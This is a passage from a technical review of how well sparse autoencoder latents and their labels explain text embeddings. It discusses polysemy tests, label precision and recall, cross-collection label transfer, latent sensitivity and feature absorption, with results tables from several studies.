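Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues designed a test specifically for this problem. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025), they introduce PS-Eval, which consists of 1,112 pairs of contexts that share a word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning, as in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth". In the other half it has different meanings, as when astronauts walk in outer space. For each context, they find the strongest latent at the target word, and then check whether it is the same latent for both contexts:

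| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same strongest latent | True positive | False positive |
| Different strongest latents | False negative | True negative |

Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that get the same latent. Precision is the share of same-latent pairs that have the same meaning. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$. Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that get different latents, so it is the most direct measure of whether the SAE separates senses.

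On layer 4 of GPT-2 small, Minegishi and colleagues compared the TopK activation function with ReLU, which keeps every positive value, and JumpReLU, which keeps values above a threshold.

| SAE | F1 | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.762 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.001 | 0.667 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| TopK, $k = 384$ | 0.655 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
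| TopK, $k = 192$ | 0.617 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| TopK, $k = 96$ | 0.649 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.20 |

The specificities are approximations calculated from precision and recall. The precision for ReLU and for TopK with $k = 192$ is calculated from F1 and recall.

They conclude that ReLU does best, although JumpReLU and TopK were designed to improve the balance between sparsity and reconstruction. ReLU has the highest F1 and also came first on layer 6, but F1 is a poor measure of whether an SAE separates senses. An SAE that gave every word the same latent in all contexts would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667. JumpReLU does almost exactly this, and all three TopK SAEs score lower. Yet TopK with $k = 384$ separates more of the different-meaning pairs than ReLU does. Its F1 is lower because it also separates many pairs with the same meaning.

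Specificity can't replace F1, because an SAE that chose latents at random would have a specificity close to 1. Evaluating an SAE therefore requires both error rates. For a public SAE on Gemma 2 2B, for example, the strongest latent was the same in 74% of same-meaning pairs and 70% of different-meaning pairs, so the strongest latent hardly depended on the word's meaning.

The TopK results are a reason for concern about Park and colleagues' SAE, which has the same number of latents, 24,576, but an average $k$ of only 32. As $k$ fell from 384 to 96, specificity fell from 0.73 to 0.20 on layer 4, and from about 0.34 to 0.19 on layer 6. Other results are more encouraging. Specificity improved starting around the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers, and text embeddings usually come from an encoder's last layer. Accuracy rose from 0.60 with 8 latents per input dimension to 0.67 with 64, before falling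 slightly at 128.

PS-Eval provides only indirect evidence about text embeddings, however, because it uses the vector at the ambiguous word itself, where information about that word should be especially strong. In the embedding of a whole passage, the strongest latent will usually reflect the subject, so comparing only the strongest latents could miss a weaker one that mixes senses. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that even in their own setting, the strongest latent may not reflect the word's meaning.

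A later study, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025), measured how differently a latent responds to different categories, not only which latent is strongest. It compared the distributions of a latent's activations on categories such as business news and sports news, with a score of 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. On four news categories, the average score was 0.37 for Gemma 2 2B's own neurons, 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents, and 0.71 for one with about 65,000.

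This supports using larger SAEs, but the categories aren't word senses, and a high score doesn't guarantee a readable latent. If a "fall" latent always activated between 2 and 3 for the season and between 4 and 5 for a drop, it would score 1. Someone reading "Varied meanings of 'fall', 2.4" would still need to know the two ranges to identify the sense.

### Can training separate the senses?

Levinson's method trains a second, much smaller SAE on the latent directions of the first. If the small SAE can rebuild a direction from a few shared parts, the main SAE receives a penalty for it. With $w_i$ as the direction of latent $i$ and $\hat{w}_i$ as the rebuilt version, the penalty is

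$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert w_i - \hat{w}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is close to 1 when the small SAE rebuilds the direction well and close to 0 when it doesn't. The constant $\sigma$ controls how quickly the penalty falls. On GPT-2 large, this reduced the average correlation between latents by 7.5%, but reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

The new latents separate the senses less cleanly than the examples suggest. For "cookies", the original latent's activity has a correlation of 0.74 with the new latent for baking and 0.88 with one of the new latents for web browsers. These values imply that the two new latents have a correlation of at least 0.32 with each other, so they must often be active on the same tokens. Consistent with this, the browser latent is described as "weaker for food mentions", not inactive.

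Nobody has reported trying this method on text embeddings. If the embedding has a component for the word itself, a penalty on the latent directions may be unable to remove the mixture of senses without making the reconstruction worse.

Keeping the SAE and changing the list would take less work. A language model could read the passage and replace "Varied meanings of 'fall' across contexts" with "fall (the season)". Readers would probably find this much clearer. But the added words would come from the passage, not the embedding, so they could make it look as if the retriever had distinguished the senses when it had not.

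## Labels that are too narrow, too broad or out of place

A latent can respond to one clear concept and still have a misleading label, usually because the labeller saw only a small or unusual part of the texts that activate it. Even when a label is accurate, its absence from a text's list of labels can mislead readers, because a latent sometimes stays inactive on a text that contains its concept.

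### What the strongest examples hide

Two measures describe how well a label fits a latent. If $A$ is the set of texts on which the latent is active and $L$ is the set of texts that fit the label, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap L|}{|L|}.$$

A label that is too narrow has low recall, and one that is too broad has low precision. Take the earlier example of a latent that responds strongly to epidemics and weakly to other harmful events. Suppose it is active on 11,500 passages, the average in Park and colleagues' SAE. With invented counts, three possible labels compare as follows:

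| Label | Top 30 passages that fit | Active passages that fit | All passages that fit | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics | 30 | 2,300 | 2,500 | 20% | 92% |
| Harmful events | 30 | 10,350 | 207,000 | 90% | 5% |
| Disasters affecting many people | 30 | 9,200 | 11,500 | 80% | 80% |

All three labels fit every one of the top 30 passages, so a labeller who sees only those passages can't tell which label is best. A label appears on a text's concept list whenever its latent is active, so recall is the chance that the label fits a text it appears on. "Epidemics" would be wrong on four out of five of the lists it appears on. Precision is the chance that a text that fits the label has that label on its list. A reader who searched the lists for "harmful events" would miss 95% of the passages about such events.

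A label can be too narrow even if it sounds broad. Latent 8033, labelled "Definitions and concept distinctions in text", may well activate most strongly on definitions, but it is active on nearly every MS MARCO passage, and the label can't fit most of them. IDF weighting hides this label because the latent is so common, but it doesn't hide the label of a rarer latent with the same problem.

### Most of the list is weak activations

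Bouchacourt and Brison provide the best evidence on how labels fare beyond the top examples. Their main activation prediction test used only the 20 strongest latents on a text, but they repeated it with all 64 active latents. These are MedGemma's average estimates of the probability that a latent is active, given its description. CURE supplied the examples for the descriptions, and NFCorpus is a collection that the SAE had not seen:

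| Latent's rank on the text | CURE | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.461 | 0.383 |
| 6–10 | 0.326 | 0.272 |
| 11–15 | 0.312 | 0.221 |
| 16–20 | 0.225 | 0.169 |
| 21–30 | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| 31–45 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 46–64 | 0.127 | 0.144 |
| Inactive | 0.061 | 0.105 |

The average estimate never exceeds 0.19 for ranks 21 to 64, which make up more than two thirds of a full list. On NFCorpus, the weakest active latents score only slightly higher than inactive ones. So for much of the list, the descriptions are little help in judging whether the latent is active.

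Narrow labels are probably only one reason. A weak latent may concern a minor theme that the judge overlooks or that comes after the 1,000-character cutoff, and MedGemma generally gives low estimates. But a reader would also have trouble noticing a minor theme. Showing only the first five or ten labels would remove many of the doubtful ones but make the explanation less complete.

Raw activations would warn readers about weak latents more reliably than the IDF-weighted scores that the students saw.

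### Asking people about the whole range

Most human studies of labels show raters the strongest examples and ask whether the label fits, which measures recall only where it is likely to be highest. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead estimated how well labels track activations across all inputs. The study used neurons in two vision models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, but the sampling problem it solved also applies to SAE latents and texts.

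One measure of how well a label fits a neuron is the correlation between the neuron's activation on an image and whether the image contains the labelled concept. Calculating it exactly for a collection of 50,000 images would require three raters to check every image, at about $600 per label. A small random sample doesn't work either, because most concepts are rare. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a lizard, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of containing none of them.

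Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. SigLIP, a model that scores how well a description fits an image, made a rough guess at which images contain the concept. The probability of picking image $x$ was

$$q(x) \propto |\bar{a}(x)\,\bar{c}_{\text{SigLIP}}(x)| + \epsilon,$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the neuron's activation and $\bar{c}_{\text{SigLIP}}$ is SigLIP's guess, both rescaled to have mean zero and standard deviation one. The small constant $\epsilon$ gives every image some chance of selection. An image that is 100 times as likely to be picked as under random sampling then counts for only 1/100 as much. This gave about the same accuracy as random sampling with a thirtieth of the images.

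Raters' mistakes were the other problem. On five neurons with unambiguous concepts, workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk were wrong 13% of the time. When a concept is rare, even careful raters can produce more false positives than true ones. Suppose that 1% of images contain the concept and two raters both report it in a certain image. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is really there is

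$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.87^2}{0.01 \times 0.87^2 + 0.99 \times 0.13^2} \approx 31\%.$$

If the concept had a 50% chance of being present before anyone looked, the same two answers would raise that chance to 98%. Using SigLIP's guess as the starting probability reduced the ratings needed by another factor of about five.

In the main study, raters saw a label and 15 images at a time and selected the images that contained the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues tested five labelling methods on 100 random neurons from each model, with 90 images per label and two raters per image. The whole study cost $720. These are the average correlations, first with the same 1% starting probability for every image and then with SigLIP's guesses:

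| Labelling method | ResNet-50, 1% | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ViT-B-16, 1% | ViT-B-16, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. The researchers think this is because it is the only one of the five methods that fits labels to the whole range of activations. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA use large language models, which can write much more detailed labels, but they did no better than simpler methods. The researchers suggest this is because both methods focus on the images that activate a neuron most strongly, which makes their labels too specific, and because the quality of their labels varies more from neuron to neuron.

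The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. The methods differ in many ways besides the range of activations they use. Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to help choose its labels, so including SigLIP's guesses in the scoring may favour it. Without them, it leads Describe-and-Dissect by only 0.02 on ResNet-50, with standard errors of 0.011 and 0.013. Its lead on ViT-B-16 is much clearer.

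All the correlations are low, but they don't show that labels for text embeddings are equally poor. Neurons often respond to several concepts, and each label here could name only one. Oikarinen and colleagues expect language models to label SAE latents better, because the examples that activate a latent most strongly should be more representative of the rest.

The design would be fairly easy to adapt to concept lists. Raters would see a label and passages sampled across the latent's activation range, including some that a cheap model classifies as fitting the label but that don't activate the latent. This would measure both recall and precision, which neither the students' tasks nor the clinicians' test did.

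### Labels from another collection

Top examples can also mislead because they all come from one collection. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, well before anyone applied SAEs to text embeddings. They embedded about 625,000 sentences from four collections with the language model BERT and looked at the ten sentences with the highest values on a given dimension.

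On dimension 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date. Those from novels described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Someone who saw only the Quora sentences would have had a convincing label that did not fit the other two collections.

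Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from 25 dimensions, compared with 14% of the random sets. But each dimension had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets from randomly chosen directions, about the same share as for the dimensions.

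Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mostly to the geometry of the embeddings. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. The four collections occupy different regions of the space, so each has a different cluster furthest along the direction. A pattern among the furthest sentences is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents that pattern everywhere.

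SAE latents are probably less prone to this than random directions, since they did much better than raw dimensions in Park and colleagues' intrusion test. But that test used only one collection, so it can't show whether a latent has the same meaning in others. The raw dimensions' poor result is compatible with the patterns found in BERT, because the annotators in the BERT study accepted patterns that covered as few as three of the ten sentences.

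Bouchacourt and Brison did test this. They wrote labels from CURE texts only and used them, unchanged, to predict activations on five other medical collections. These are the average correlations, for the latents of their main SAE and for the dimensions of the original BGE embeddings:

| Collection | SAE latents | BGE dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | 0.440 | 0.210 |
| MIRIAD | 0.334 | 0.202 |
| R2MED Bioinformatics | 0.290 | 0.110 |
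| R2MED Medical Sciences | 0.286 | 0.086 |
| NFCorpus | 0.257 | 0.149 |
| R2MED Biology | 0.226 | 0.052 |

The latents' labels keep between half and three quarters of their correlation, which is a substantial loss, but they are still informative. The dimensions' labels are almost useless on the biology questions, much as we would expect from the BERT results.

The loss could come from the labels, but the latents may also respond to different things in the new texts, or those texts may be harder for the judge. Writing new labels from each collection's own top texts would help separate these explanations. If the new labels predict activations much better than the old ones, the old ones were too specific to CURE.

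One printed example seems to have a label that is too specific. The query "Can pheromones or sun trigger/cause allergy?" and its top result, an article about itchy rashes caused by sunlight, both activate a latent labelled "anaphylaxis", which is a severe and sudden allergic reaction. The latent probably responds to allergies in general, but the five CURE passages and five queries used to label it may have been about severe ones. A patient who saw "anaphylaxis" given as a reason for this result could be needlessly alarmed.

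### When a latent stays silent

The opposite problem occurs when a text contains a latent's concept but doesn't activate the latent. Tian, Tian and Hu (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025) measured how often this happens with SAEs trained on the internal activations of language models. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 short excerpts that activate it and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

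They left labels out of the process so that a bad label couldn't make a good latent look insensitive. When they added automatic descriptions to the instructions, fewer of the new texts activated the latent. They attribute this to descriptions that were too general or imprecise, which is some direct evidence that labels can be too broad.

Their most detailed results come from an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (2%) to a fifth or fewer. Most interpretable latents are therefore fairly reliable, but a high interpretability score doesn't guarantee reliability. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.24.

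A human check supports the method. Of 62 new texts that had failed to activate their latent, annotators rated 79% indistinguishable from the real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of excerpts that did activate the latent. At least one annotator was also an author, but the annotators didn't know which kind of text they were judging.

Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. It was higher when more latents could be active at once. These averages may be too high, since Tian and colleagues had to exclude latents that were rare or that depended on a longer context. For the largest SAEs, this removed 79% of the latents.

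A concept list can have gaps even when sensitivity is good. If a text contains five concepts and each has a 90% chance of activating its latent, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is missing is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. We don't know the right figure for text embeddings, but gaps do occur. In the earlier example of newborns on retinoids, the list missed the blood tests.

### How a specific latent replaces a general one

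Some silences follow from the way SAEs are trained. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe what happens when one concept always implies another, as kidney stones imply kidney disease. Suppose that an embedding has one number for kidney disease and one for whatever distinguishes kidney stones from other kidney diseases. A text about kidney failure is then $(1, 0)$ and a text about kidney stones is $(1, 1)$. An SAE can rebuild both texts exactly in two ways:

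| | Directions of the two latents | Active on kidney failure | Active on kidney stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ | The first | Both |
| Absorbed | $(1, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$ | The first | Only the second |

The second solution needs only one latent for the text about kidney stones, so training for sparsity favours it. The encoder can keep the first latent inactive for this text by using the weights $(1, -1)$, which give 1 for kidney failure and 0 for kidney stones. The kidney stones latent now includes the direction for kidney disease, which is why this is called absorption. The text's embedding still contains that direction, and the SAE still reconstructs it, but the label "kidney disease" no longer appears in the text's list.

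Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. When four features occurred independently, a small SAE recovered all of them. They then changed the data so that one feature, present in 5% of cases, occurred only with another, present in 25%. The latent for the more common feature failed to activate whenever the rarer one was present, a fifth of the times it should have been active.

They also found it in real SAEs. One latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B is active on most tokens that start with "s" but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" is active instead, and its direction contains a component for the initial letter. Switching that latent off made the model worse at naming the first letter, but had little effect once the researchers had removed the letter component from its direction, so the latent was supplying the letter through that component.

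Absorption occurred in every language model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. In SAEs with few active latents, letter latents tended to be rarely wrong but to miss many tokens. In those with many active latents, they tended to catch more tokens but to be wrong more often. If this holds for text embeddings, missing labels would be more likely with Park and colleagues' $k = 32$ than with a larger $k$.

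Bouchacourt and Brison's kidney stones example gives some indirect evidence of partial absorption in text embeddings. The latent "kidney disease" activates at only 0.08 on the passage about kidney stones, compared with 0.27 on the passage about primary hyperparathyroidism. Partial absorption would explain this, but it's also possible that the latent mostly concerns other kidney problems.

O'Neill and colleagues found many groups in which a general "parent" latent is active together with more specific "children". In their smallest astrophysics SAE, parents and children were active together about 11 times as often as the children were with each other. This shows that general latents don't always turn off when more specific ones are active. However, the researchers found the groups by looking for latents that are active together, so they would have missed a parent that was completely absorbed.

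### One concept, several latents

A general concept can also be missing from an explanation because the SAE has no latent for it. As SAEs get larger, a latent for mathematics may split into latents for narrower topics such as algebra and geometry. Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for tokens starting with a capital "L" and a small "l". Splitting does little harm if the labels show how the latents are related, but a reader who checks only for "mathematics" would wrongly conclude that a text on algebra has nothing to do with mathematics.

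The problem is worse when the labels don't show that a concept has been split. Park and colleagues give latents 4166 and 8306 the same label. If these really are two latents, they may be parts of a split concept. Giving the labeller both sets of top passages and asking how they differ would be an easy way to fix identical or nearly identical labels.

Another option is to treat several latents as one concept. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues did this for SAEs on image embeddings in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), using images in which people had marked the visible attributes. Their algorithm picks the latent that best matches an attribute, sets aside the images that latent covers, and looks for another latent that matches the remaining images. It stops when adding another latent no longer improves the match.

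Suppose 100 images show a striped belly, and three latents are active on 40, 35 and 15 of them, with no overlap and no false positives. The best single latent has a recall of 40%, but the three together have a recall of 90%. In the actual tests, groups of latents consistently matched the attributes better than single latents did.

Klotz and colleagues also checked the matches with pairs of artificial images that differ in one attribute. If the belly changes from plain to striped, the latents matched to stripes should switch on. Larger SAEs matched the annotations better but often did worse on this test, so the researchers recommend a moderate size. To run a similar test on text, one could add or remove one statement, such as a recommendation for blood tests, embed both versions, and check whether any label on the list changes accordingly.
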